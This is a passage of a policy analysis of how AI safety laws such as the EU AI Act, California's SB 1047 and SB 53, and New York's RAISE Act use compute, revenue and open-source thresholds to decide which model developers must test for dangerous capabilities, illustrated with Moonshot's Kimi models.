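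Sacks's figure also does not apply to every leading model. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is under ten times the proposed threshold.

His prediction about what will happen eventually is better supported. Many start-ups can already afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, and computing keeps getting cheaper. But few start-ups train a large model from scratch, so the law would cover "most of Silicon Valley" only if it also applied to companies that adapt other developers' models.

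A law could impose a frontier developer's duties on a small company by accident. *More on SB 53* reads California's law as imposing no duties on a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. A reader's comment beneath it disputes this, because the law counts the compute of the original training run plus any later modifications. If a federal law copied this wording with a threshold of 10^25 operations, and courts agreed with the reader, a two-person company that fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would owe the duties of a frontier developer. Congress could prevent this by stating that developers count only the compute they use themselves, though that would also exempt anyone who used little compute to make an existing model more dangerous.

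Anthropic's public defence of the draft has mostly dealt with other criticisms. A spokesperson quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) said the draft contained "sensible policies" for Congress to act on. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, gave a longer reply, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He said the draft had copied its "risk thresholds" from California law. But California's compute threshold is 10^26, so he must have meant the number of deaths or the amount of damage that counts as a catastrophe.

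Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish comes closest to an answer on compute, warning that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss highly capable models. He expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers. If he is right, the company is less likely to have chosen the figure to burden its rivals. But that doesn't answer Sacks's point about fixed costs, because Anthropic can afford to comply and a start-up may not be able to.

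Anthropic was also under pressure from people who wanted a stronger bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would change the text in response to such criticism. Cimino most clearly promised to change the provisions that override state law, a change that would not help the small developers Sacks wants to protect.

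### How a revenue threshold changes behaviour

One way to meet Sacks's objection is to add a revenue threshold, as the states have done. *More on SB 53* explains that economists generally dislike such thresholds because they impose different costs on companies engaged in the same activity. They also create a cliff, where one more dollar of revenue brings a set of new duties. The usual example is France, where a threshold of 50 employees gives firms a reason to stop growing at 49. In AI, a cliff could mean that fewer small developers grow large enough to challenge the incumbents.

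The added cost of crossing the $500 million revenue threshold is probably too small to hold back a successful AI company. Suppose the heavier duties cost $5 million a year and a developer makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue. It would need another $25 million in revenue to recover the cost, so it would be worse off with revenue between $500 million and $525 million than just below the threshold. A company whose revenue triples each year would pass through that range in little more than two weeks. A slow-growing company would have more reason to stay below the threshold.

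Timing may be a bigger problem, because SB 53 uses the previous year's revenue. If a company first passes $500 million in 2027 and has a model that would look bad in a published risk assessment, it has a good reason to release the model before January 2028.

A revenue threshold can also encourage large companies to outsource training. A bank with $10 billion in revenue that trained its own model above 10^26 FLOP would have the heavier duties. If it instead paid an independent laboratory $100 million to train the same model, the laboratory's revenue could stay below $500 million, and California's rule on affiliates would not apply because the bank does not control the laboratory. Neither company would have a duty to test the model.

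About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, according to figures cited in *More on SB 53*, and many of them are banks, hospital systems and retailers. The threshold gives them all a slight reason to license a model rather than build one. *More on SB 53* concedes that this hardly matters now, because nearly all would license one anyway.

### Two meanings of proportionate regulation

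Bommasani and colleagues advise against most thresholds based on general properties of the developer, such as headcount. They point out that small organisations, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. Even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could look fairly small by headcount. Such thresholds can also cover big companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI research spending largely avoids this last problem, but it would still miss a developer that built a dangerous model cheaply.

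They accept some exemptions for small firms, but recommend choosing a threshold that suits the purpose of the law. An exemption based on revenue or headcount may be appropriate if legislators want to encourage start-ups, but if the aim is to prevent the misuse of dangerous capabilities, legislators should look at how models perform in tests of those capabilities.

Bommasani and colleagues describe good regulation as proportionate, meaning that an organisation's duties match the risk it creates and that it has the resources to comply. Laws such as SB 53 try to meet both conditions. For a start-up with a harmless model, both conditions favour light duties. They conflict when a start-up builds a dangerous model, because the risk justifies testing that the company may be unable to afford. A revenue threshold resolves that conflict by exempting the company from testing, even though the state could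 pay for the tests instead.

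## Capable models whose developers fall below the line

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only large models. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered, so a law aimed at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He thought the main question was whether to set the threshold by cost and computation or to judge a system's actual risks regardless of either.

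Newsom's veto message gives no example of a dangerous small model and proposes no other trigger. He did complain that the bill ignored whether a system is used in a high-risk environment, takes part in critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Those criteria suit medical software better than the catastrophes SB 1047 was meant to prevent, since someone can ask a chatbot for help with a pathogen without being in a high-risk environment. Mowshowitz objected at the time that a law cannot enforce limits on use against people who already have a dangerous system, so it has to make developers build the system safely.

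Newsom's point about small models was also a poor reason for a veto. If SB 1047 missed some dangerous models, the legislature could have extended it. The veto instead left California with no testing duty for models of any size. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the compute threshold and adds a revenue threshold for the heavier duties, so it is even less likely to cover small developers.

He could still have been right about the risk. Set out in full, the argument is:

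1. How dangerous a model is depends on what it can do, whoever made it.
2. A small developer can build a model with dangerous capabilities, or derive one from someone else's model.
3. Rules based on compute, cost or revenue exempt some of these developers from testing.
4. Nothing else obliges them to test.
5. Therefore, a developer can legally release a dangerous model without testing it.

The conclusion is only about what the law permits. Some developers test their models even when the law doesn't require it, so the number of capable models that go untested also depends on how much voluntary testing developers do.

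### Does danger depend only on the model?

The risk from a model also depends on how many people use it, and large companies usually have more users. If one user in ten million would try to build a weapon, a company with a billion users would have about a hundred such users, and a start-up with 10,000 users would probably have none. A developer's size is therefore some guide to the risk from a model it runs on its own servers.

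Developer size is a much worse guide to the reach of open-weight models, because other companies can host them. Moonshot AI had promised to release the weights of its Kimi K3 model by 27 July 2026, and on that day Willison (2026) found seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. The reach of an open-weight model depends on how useful it is, so a tiny laboratory could release a very popular one.

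A small developer may also have weaker safeguards, which would make its model more dangerous than an equally capable one from a company that monitors its users.

### Can a small developer build a dangerous model?

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) lists four ways to get a capable model without a large training run: distillation, quantization (storing an existing model's parameters with less precision), pruning (removing the less useful parameters), and sparse upcycling (copying parts of a dense model to start a mixture-of-experts model).

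Quantization and pruning mostly make a model cheaper to run. Pruning a public model adds little danger because an attacker could already use the original, although the smaller version may run on ordinary hardware. A developer adds more risk by teaching a derived model new abilities, removing its safeguards, or copying abilities from a closed model into an open one.

Companies routinely build on each other's models. According to Fortune (2026), the coding start-up Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its Composer 2 agent, and Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model.

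Building a strong model from scratch is harder. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Developers with less compute can run fewer experiments, so they may also be slower to discover better methods.

A model's active parameters give some idea of how far good methods can compensate for limited training compute. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open-weight model that uses 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters for each token. At release, it ranked first or second among open-weight models on most coding and agent tests. Its pre-training would have to cover about 72 trillion tokens, twice as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-235B, to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and about 725 trillion to reach California's. But the model was clearly behind on expert-level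 science, which is more relevant to chemical and biological weapons than coding is.

The best outside evidence on dangerous abilities concerns hacking. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests:

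| Test | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for exploiting 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited so fully that the attacker could run any code | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
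| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the top two |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this gap. A model trained on another's answers might learn common skills well but miss the hardest ones, which appear in few examples. If so, small developers that rely on distillation will stay some way behind the best models on the most dangerous tasks.

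A model can be dangerous even if others are more capable. Kimi K3 once completed the simulated network attack without help, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone gives it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network would usually be harder to attack.

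Moonshot had far less compute than the American leaders, but it was not a tiny company. Its results support the claim about small developers if "small" means low revenue or modest compute. They are weak evidence that a company of ten people could train such a model from scratch, though that company could fine-tune Moonshot's model.

### Five developers under four rules

The number of capable models a rule misses depends on which measure of developer size it uses. The table applies four rules to five invented developers, all of which offer their models in Europe, California and New York. It uses Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million per 10^25 FLOP and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor first signed.

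| Developer and model | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | First RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded start-up with $50 million in revenue; 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Must test | Must test | Basic report only | Must test |
| Large company; 8 × 10^25 FLOP | Must test | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Small lab that distils a strong model; 3 × 10^24 FLOP | No duty to test | No duty | No duty | No duty |
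| University group that fine-tunes an open model | No duty to test | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Maker of a narrow biological model; 10^24 FLOP | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |

The start-up trained its model with 20 times the computing power set as the EU's threshold, so the EU presumes the model poses systemic risk. The training run cost $140 million, which exceeds the $100 million thresholds in SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act. But the start-up's low revenue puts it in SB 53's lighter tier, which doesn't require it to test the model. If computing prices keep falling at the rate Heim and Koessler report, the same run would cost less than $100 million after about a year, and neither SB 1047 nor the first RAISE Act would cover it.

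**The large company** trained its model with eight times the EU's compute threshold, but only 80% of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the three American texts. The American rules apply only to developers that exceed that threshold, so the company's revenue makes no difference. This assumes the company has never trained a model above that threshold. If it had, SB 53 would require it to follow a safety framework.

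The small lab used 30% of the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, and the compute used to train the stronger model it distilled doesn't count. The EU treats the lab's model as general-purpose, so the lab has documentation and copyright duties, but the safety chapter of the European Commission's code of practice is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk if it learned that the model was unusually capable. SB 1047 and SB 53 do not apply because the lab used only 3% of their compute threshold. The first RAISE Act had a special rule for distilled models, but this one cost $2.1 million to train, below the rule's $5 million minimum. The lab would also fall short of the $100 million minimum for total spending.

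**The university group** spends about $7,000 to fine-tune a model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, using another 10^22 FLOP. In the EU, the original provider keeps the testing duty after such a small change. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) adds that models developed for research can qualify for full or partial exemptions. SB 1047's rule for modified models would have applied only if the third party invested at least $10 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Neither SB 53 nor the first RAISE Act applies, because the total is below 10^26 FLOP even if the group has to count the original training run. The first RAISE Act also exempted academic research at accredited universities.

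**The biological model** falls outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models because it does only a narrow set of tasks. Its compute is 1% of the American threshold, and SB 53 covers only foundation models, which must be general-purpose. President Biden's executive order would have covered it, because its compute was ten times the order's separate threshold for biological models.

The executive order's approach addresses Newsom's worry about specialised models fairly directly, because a legislator can set a lower compute threshold for a field where small models may be dangerous without lowering it for everyone. It would not help with the distilled model, which has broad abilities but took little compute to train.

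A legislator could also widen a compute rule to include models that perform as well as those above the threshold. Transformer notes that some versions of SB 1047 did this, and calls the clause "a bit of a fudge", but thinks such compromises are sometimes necessary when the technology moves so fast. The distilled model would have to be tested if it performed as well as the models above the threshold, but someone would first have to find out whether it did.

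### Companies with large budgets and little revenue

The start-up in the table resembles several real companies. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025 before releasing a product. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 and had nothing for sale. Either company could afford to train many models above 10^26 FLOP, but SB 53 would keep it in the lighter tier while its revenue stayed low.

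Chinese developers of open-weight models also earn little revenue relative to their technical standing. LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026) gives figures for four of them, converted here at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Developer | Revenue reported for 2026 | Latest annualised rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | $142 million, January to June | $1.6 billion, August |
| MiniMax | $117 million, January to June | Over $800 million, August |
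| DeepSeek | About $71 million, January to July | Not given |
| Moonshot | Not given | Over $300 million, June |

An annualised rate projects a year's revenue from recent sales, and LatePost warns that companies calculate it in different ways. SB 53 uses actual revenue from the previous calendar year. DeepSeek's revenue in 2025 was about $7 million, though the law would also count the hedge fund High-Flyer's revenue if the same owner controls both.

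Some of these companies may not stay below the threshold for long. If Zhipu earned revenue at its August rate throughout the second half of the year, its 2026 revenue would be about $940 million. MiniMax's would be about $517 million. Each would become a large frontier developer in January 2027 if it had also trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP.

A delay of up to a year is long in this industry. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 in April, K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October. Under SB 53, the company's size would have been based on its 2025 revenue for all four releases.

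### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that anyone can now download it. It scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. K3.1 Pro has the same base model as K3, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the improvement to much more post-training, mainly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

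The company also measured the model's hacking ability before releasing the weights, and tried to reduce it by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, which asks models to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
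| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and by Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's model was already slightly better at these tasks.

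Moonshot had finished K3's pre-training by July, so the cuts can only have affected later training. Someone with the weights could try to train the missing skills back in, although they would need suitable data and perhaps a lot of compute. The version without the cuts gives a rough idea of how capable the retrained model might be.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this account of the hacking tests unusually frank for a model launch. He also notes that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights came out, when it was too late to stop the release.

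Moonshot was a small developer by revenue. *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) puts its annual recurring revenue at $200 million in April and $300 million in June. LatePost reports that this figure first passed $100 million in March, so Moonshot's 2025 revenue was almost certainly far below $500 million. *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) reports that investors still valued the company at about $50 billion in a recent private funding round.

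To see which laws reach the model, one has to estimate its training compute. K3 uses 104 billion active parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. If Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did Kimi K2, pre-training took:

6 × (104 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just below the EU's threshold, and K3.1 Pro's extra post-training would probably push it over. With 36 trillion tokens, the number Alibaba used for Qwen3-235B, the total would be 2.2 × 10^25 before any post-training. To reach California's threshold of 10^26, Moonshot would need about 160 trillion tokens, or several times as much compute for post-training as for pre-training.

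| Law | Does it require Moonshot to test K3.1 Pro? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably, if Moonshot offers the model in the EU, because the model is probably above 10^25 FLOP |
| California's SB 53 | No. The model is probably below 10^26 FLOP, and Moonshot's 2025 revenue was too low for the heavier duties in any case |
| New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | No. Neither takes effect until January 2027, and both use California's thresholds |

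An open-weight model with strong hacking skills was therefore available to anyone in California, and the state's law on advanced AI did not require its developer, Moonshot, to test it. This is a clear gap in the law, although Moonshot chose to test the model.

### What else might make a developer test

SB 53 requires small frontier developers to produce a transparency report, but the report doesn't have to mention dangerous capabilities, and developers below 10^26 FLOP don't have to produce one at all. The state can learn from the report that a model exists, which could help if officials then decided to test it themselves.

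General liability law is a better candidate. Someone hurt by a model can sue its developer for negligence, and a court would ask whether the developer took reasonable care. If most of the industry tests for a danger, a company that skipped the test would have trouble defending itself. Liability law applies to developers of every size and doesn't need a definition of a frontier model.

The incentive to test is weakest for small companies, because a company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and a $1 million evaluation would prevent it. A large company expects to lose $1 million in damages if it doesn't test, so the evaluation is worth about what it costs. A start-up with $20 million in assets expects to lose only $20,000, because it would go bankrupt before paying the full amount. Compulsory insurance could correct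 this, but none of the laws in the table requires it.

Victims may also struggle to win a lawsuit against the developer, because the direct cause of the harm would often be a criminal, who may have modified an open-weight model, and because the developer may be in another country. And a lawsuit comes after the damage, while testing is supposed to prevent it.

Government institutes can test a model without imposing any duty on its developer. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American institutes published their results, which showed that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks. Moonshot went ahead with the release. The institutes' work gave defenders useful information at no cost to Moonshot, but the way the company hosted the model limited them to a few tests, and they had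 no power to delay the release.

### How much testing developers report

The gap in the law would matter much less if most small developers tested their models voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as help with biological or cyber attacks. Meta, xAI, Zhipu and DeepSeek did not.

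This count misses tests that companies kept private, and some practices have changed since then. It is also only partly about small developers, because Meta had more revenue than OpenAI or Anthropic but reported less testing. This suggests that whether a company tests does not depend mainly on money. Three of the four companies that reported little testing had made open weights central to their releases, and testing before release matters most for open-weight models.

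The figures for specialised biological models are worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. The survey gives little reason to think that these tools' developers routinely look for dangerous uses, although a tool without safeguards may still have been tested, and many of the tools are probably harmless. None of the four rules in the table covers this kind of developer.

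Voluntary reports are also useful only if people believe them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, and that some of the evidence is too sensitive to publish. Moonshot had a commercial reason to report both a strong model and a responsible release. Its figures may well be accurate, but the company chose the test, ran it and decided what to publish.

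### Whether the leaders' tests are enough

Small developers usually trail the frontier, so a larger laboratory may already have tested models with similar abilities. For example, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025 but trailed the leading American ones, and Moonshot's K3 was behind them on hacking eight months later.

How much this helps depends on what the larger laboratory found. Transformer proposed in 2024 that developers test each new generation of leading models, and that regulators raise the threshold if nothing dangerous turns up. If the leading models are harmless, weaker models of the same kind probably are too, and testing them would waste money. If a leading model is dangerous, there is reason to test the models of developers a few months behind, because they will soon have similar abilities.

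The leading developers have already reached that point in hacking. UK AISI, quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), expects defenders to have only "a short window to prepare" before today's best cyber abilities may become available without the same safeguards. In biology, a developer a year behind the companies that added safeguards in 2025 may now have a model that needs the same safeguards.

Testing a leading company's model also provides no information about another company's safeguards, and it may miss areas where the other company's model is more capable. A small developer that trains heavily on biological data could overtake the leaders in biology while staying far behind in general ability.

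Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as general-purpose ones no more than a year behind the state of the art, regardless of the developer's size. They propose that outside auditors examine every developer of such systems, and examine those closest to the state of the art more deeply. Moonshot would get a lighter audit than Anthropic, and a developer three years behind would get none.

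## What open-source exemptions cover

Moonshot had no duty under California's law to test Kimi K3.1 Pro because the model had probably used too little compute and the company had earned too little revenue, not because the weights were open. Open models usually escape testing duties for the same reasons. The EU's exemption for open-source models lifts only documentation duties, and the laws of California and New York have no such exemption.

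### What the EU lifts from open models

Under the AI Act's text as of July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers of general-purpose models have four main duties. Article 53(2) lifts two of them for open-source models, and Article 54(6) exempts foreign providers of these models from appointing an EU representative. Neither exemption applies to models with systemic risk.

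| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
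| Evaluation and the other Article 55 duties | No | No | Yes |

An American laboratory that released an open-source model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would need only the copyright policy and the summary of training data. If it trained the model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have to meet every requirement in the last column unless the Commission accepted that the model was an exception. The exemption therefore never removes a duty to test, because that duty applies only to models the exemption doesn't cover.

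Providers of exempt models don't have to keep technical documentation, which would otherwise have to cover how they tested the model and what the tests found. The Commission can still demand information, but it has less evidence to help it find models that are more capable than expected from their compute.

The European Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models contribute to research and economic growth, and that a developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions has already been fairly transparent. Publishing those things reveals little about the training data, so the copyright duties remain. The same reasoning supports keeping a duty to test, since the weights alone don't show whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and someone has to run tests to find out.

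The Act gives open-source AI systems, the products that developers build around models, a broader exemption. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that these systems fall outside the Act unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or come under the transparency rules in Article 50. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

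### What counts as open source

Many open-weight models do not qualify for the open-source exemption. The European Commission refuses it unless the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Its guidelines give examples of acceptable and unacceptable licence terms.

| Subject | Acceptable | Loses the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Proportionate limits on uses that seriously threaten safety or rights | Research-only or non-commercial licences; an extra licence above a certain number of users |
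| Access | Reasonable identity checks for security | Payment |
| Redistribution | Requirements to credit the developer or keep the same licence terms | A ban on sharing the model |
| Paid services | Optional support or premium versions | Support that users must buy, or without which the model does not work |
| Hosting | Paid services alongside a free download | Access only through the provider's own site, with fees or advertising |
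| Personal data | Processing strictly for security | Collecting data as a condition of access |

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires a separate agreement from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so it is not open source as the Commission interprets the term. The largest Llama 3.1 model would lose the exemption anyway, because its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

The provider must also publish the weights, a description of the architecture and enough information for others to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. It does not have to publish the training data.

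The ban on monetisation can favour richer developers. A small laboratory loses the exemption if it gives its model to academics but charges businesses, while a large company can keep the exemption by giving the same model to everyone and earning money from optional services. The Commission makes an exception for transactions between microenterprises, but not for small firms in general.

### Exemptions in the American texts

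SB 53 has no open-source exemption, and its definitions clearly include open releases. In the text reproduced by AGORA, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Someone who publishes the weights of a model above 10^26 FLOP must therefore produce the same report as someone who sells access to it. The law's one small allowance for open developers is that a large developer's safety framework has to explain how it secures only "unreleased model weights", so publishing weights on purpose does not count as a security failure.

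SB 1047 made a similar allowance. It required developers to be able to shut a model down, which they cannot do to copies on other people's computers. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), limited this duty to copies that the developer controls, but developers of open models still had to test them.

New York's RAISE Act has no exception for open-source models. The New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* lists only two exceptions, one for academic research at accredited colleges and universities and one for Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power for research in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that California has no academic exemption.

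New York's exemption is broader than it needs to be, because it can cover a release as well as the research that led to it. A university could train a model above the threshold, publish the weights as part of its research and have no duties under the Act. This rarely matters at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, since few universities can spend $70 million on one training run. A shared computing centre makes such a run more plausible, though.

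Illinois SB 315 uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, which apply regardless of how a developer releases its model. An open-source exemption would matter more in a federal law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because a well-funded university or a small open-source company could afford to exceed it.

Most exemptions from testing duties currently come from the thresholds. Removing the EU's open-source exemption would give small developers more paperwork but would not require any of them to test a model. Legislators would have to change the thresholds to bring more open models under a testing duty.

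### When someone modifies an open model

Anyone can download an open model and train it further, so the law also has to specify who must test the modified model. If everyone who modified a model had to test it, thousands of people who make minor changes would need a safety team. But if only the original developer had to run tests, someone else could add a dangerous ability afterward without having to test the model again.

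Under the European Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the changes significantly affect the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the original had systemic risk, the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the full Article 55 duties. Otherwise, it only has to document its own changes and the data it used.

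The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. Its *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below the one-third threshold.

A threshold of one-third of the original compute is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. DeepSeek, for example, greatly improved the mematical ability of Alibaba's model by fine-tuning it with less than a thousandth of the original compute. The Commission could still argue that a modification below the threshold significantly changed a model's systemic risk, because the one-third test is only indicative. But a modifier who relies on that test will assume the duties don't apply.

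The rule also leaves a gap just below the threshold for systemic risk. Suppose an open model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The Commission's counting rules include the compute behind the starting weights, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. But the second company added only 22%, so it does not become a provider, and the first developer is not responsible for a model that someone else trained further, so apparently nobody has to test it. The gap exists for any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

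Casper, Bailey and Schreier would not count the compute used to train open models that a developer gets for free, because the amount is often impossible to find out and the models' abilities are already available to everyone. A company could exploit this exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then continuing to train it with the count reset to zero. To prevent this, they suggest still counting the compute for anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months, and treating companies in a formal partnership as one developer. They also accept that legislators may want a separate rule for models that were already above the threshold, since modest further training can change such a model considerably.

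### SB 1047's fixed minimum

Under SB 1047, a modifier counted as a developer, with all the testing duties, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model and spent more than $10 million doing so. An earlier draft, quoted in Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, set the threshold at 25% of the original training compute. A later version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, replaced that percentage with the fixed compute figure, and the final text added the cost requirement.

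For an original model trained with 10^26 FLOP, SB 1047's fixed rule and the EU's relative rule give almost the same result. For one trained with 10^27 FLOP, the EU's rule would let a modifier use up to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which costs about $230 million, without becoming a provider. SB 1047's minimum would have stayed at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $21 million.

Below that minimum, SB 1047 left the responsibility with the first developer. The developer's testing procedure had to cover the risks from later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and removing safeguards. The bill also banned releasing a model if it or versions derived from it posed an unreasonable risk. This suits open models because the first developer knows the model best and can test it without safeguards before anyone downloads it.

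The final text's definition of a derivative was flawed, though. Read literally, it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude nearly all such copies. The separate duty to test for later modifications had no minimum cost, so the developer would still have had to consider cheap fine-tuning.

### SB 53's unclear wording

California's current law does not settle whether someone who modifies a model must count the compute the first developer used to train it. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use" to train a frontier model, which suggests that modifiers count only their own. But the next subdivision, on how to count a model's compute, includes compute for "the original training run" and for later changes the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model".

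The narrower reading is more plausible. If modifiers inherited the whole total, the words about what the person has used would be redundant. The "preceding foundation model" could be the developer's own, as when a company keeps training last year's model. The legislature also said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

Some companies may still follow the broader reading to be safe. *California SB 53*, a compliance guide from the law firm Nelson Mullins, advises companies to list every foundation model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and estimate its cumulative compute. New York has the same problem, because its compute count also includes the original training run and later modifications, according to Morrison Foerster.

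The broader reading would have odd results. A bank with $10 billion in revenue that spent $7,000 fine-tuning an open model above 10^26 FLOP would become a large frontier developer and need a safety framework. A start-up that spent $50 million modifying the same model would only have to file the basic report.

### One model under three rules

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of $140 million. A start-up with $50 million in revenue trains it further and releases the result in Europe and California. The table shows which duties the start-up would have, depending on how much compute it adds.

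| Compute added | Cost | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, own compute only | SB 53, inherited compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | $7,000 | No duty to test | No duty to test | No duty | Basic report |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP | $28 million | No duty to test | Must test | No duty | Basic report |
| 8 × 10^25 FLOP | $56 million | Must test | Must test | No duty | Basic report |
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | $84 million | Must test | Must test | Basic report | Basic report |

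A third of the original compute is 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so the start-up in the second row does not become a provider in the EU, as long as it knows or can estimate how much compute the first developer used. If the first developer keeps that figure secret and the start-up can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the systemic-risk threshold instead. This would make the start-up's threshold 20 times lower, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and it would have to test.

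The smallest modifications may be the most worrying, since a model's safeguards could be removed for $7,000. SB 1047 would have required the first developer to test for this before release. The Commission thinks a provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third threshold will change the risk, which implies that the provider should consider smaller ones. Under SB 53, the first developer's duty depends on what it promised in its framework, if its revenue was high enough to need one.

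### Arguments for exempting open models

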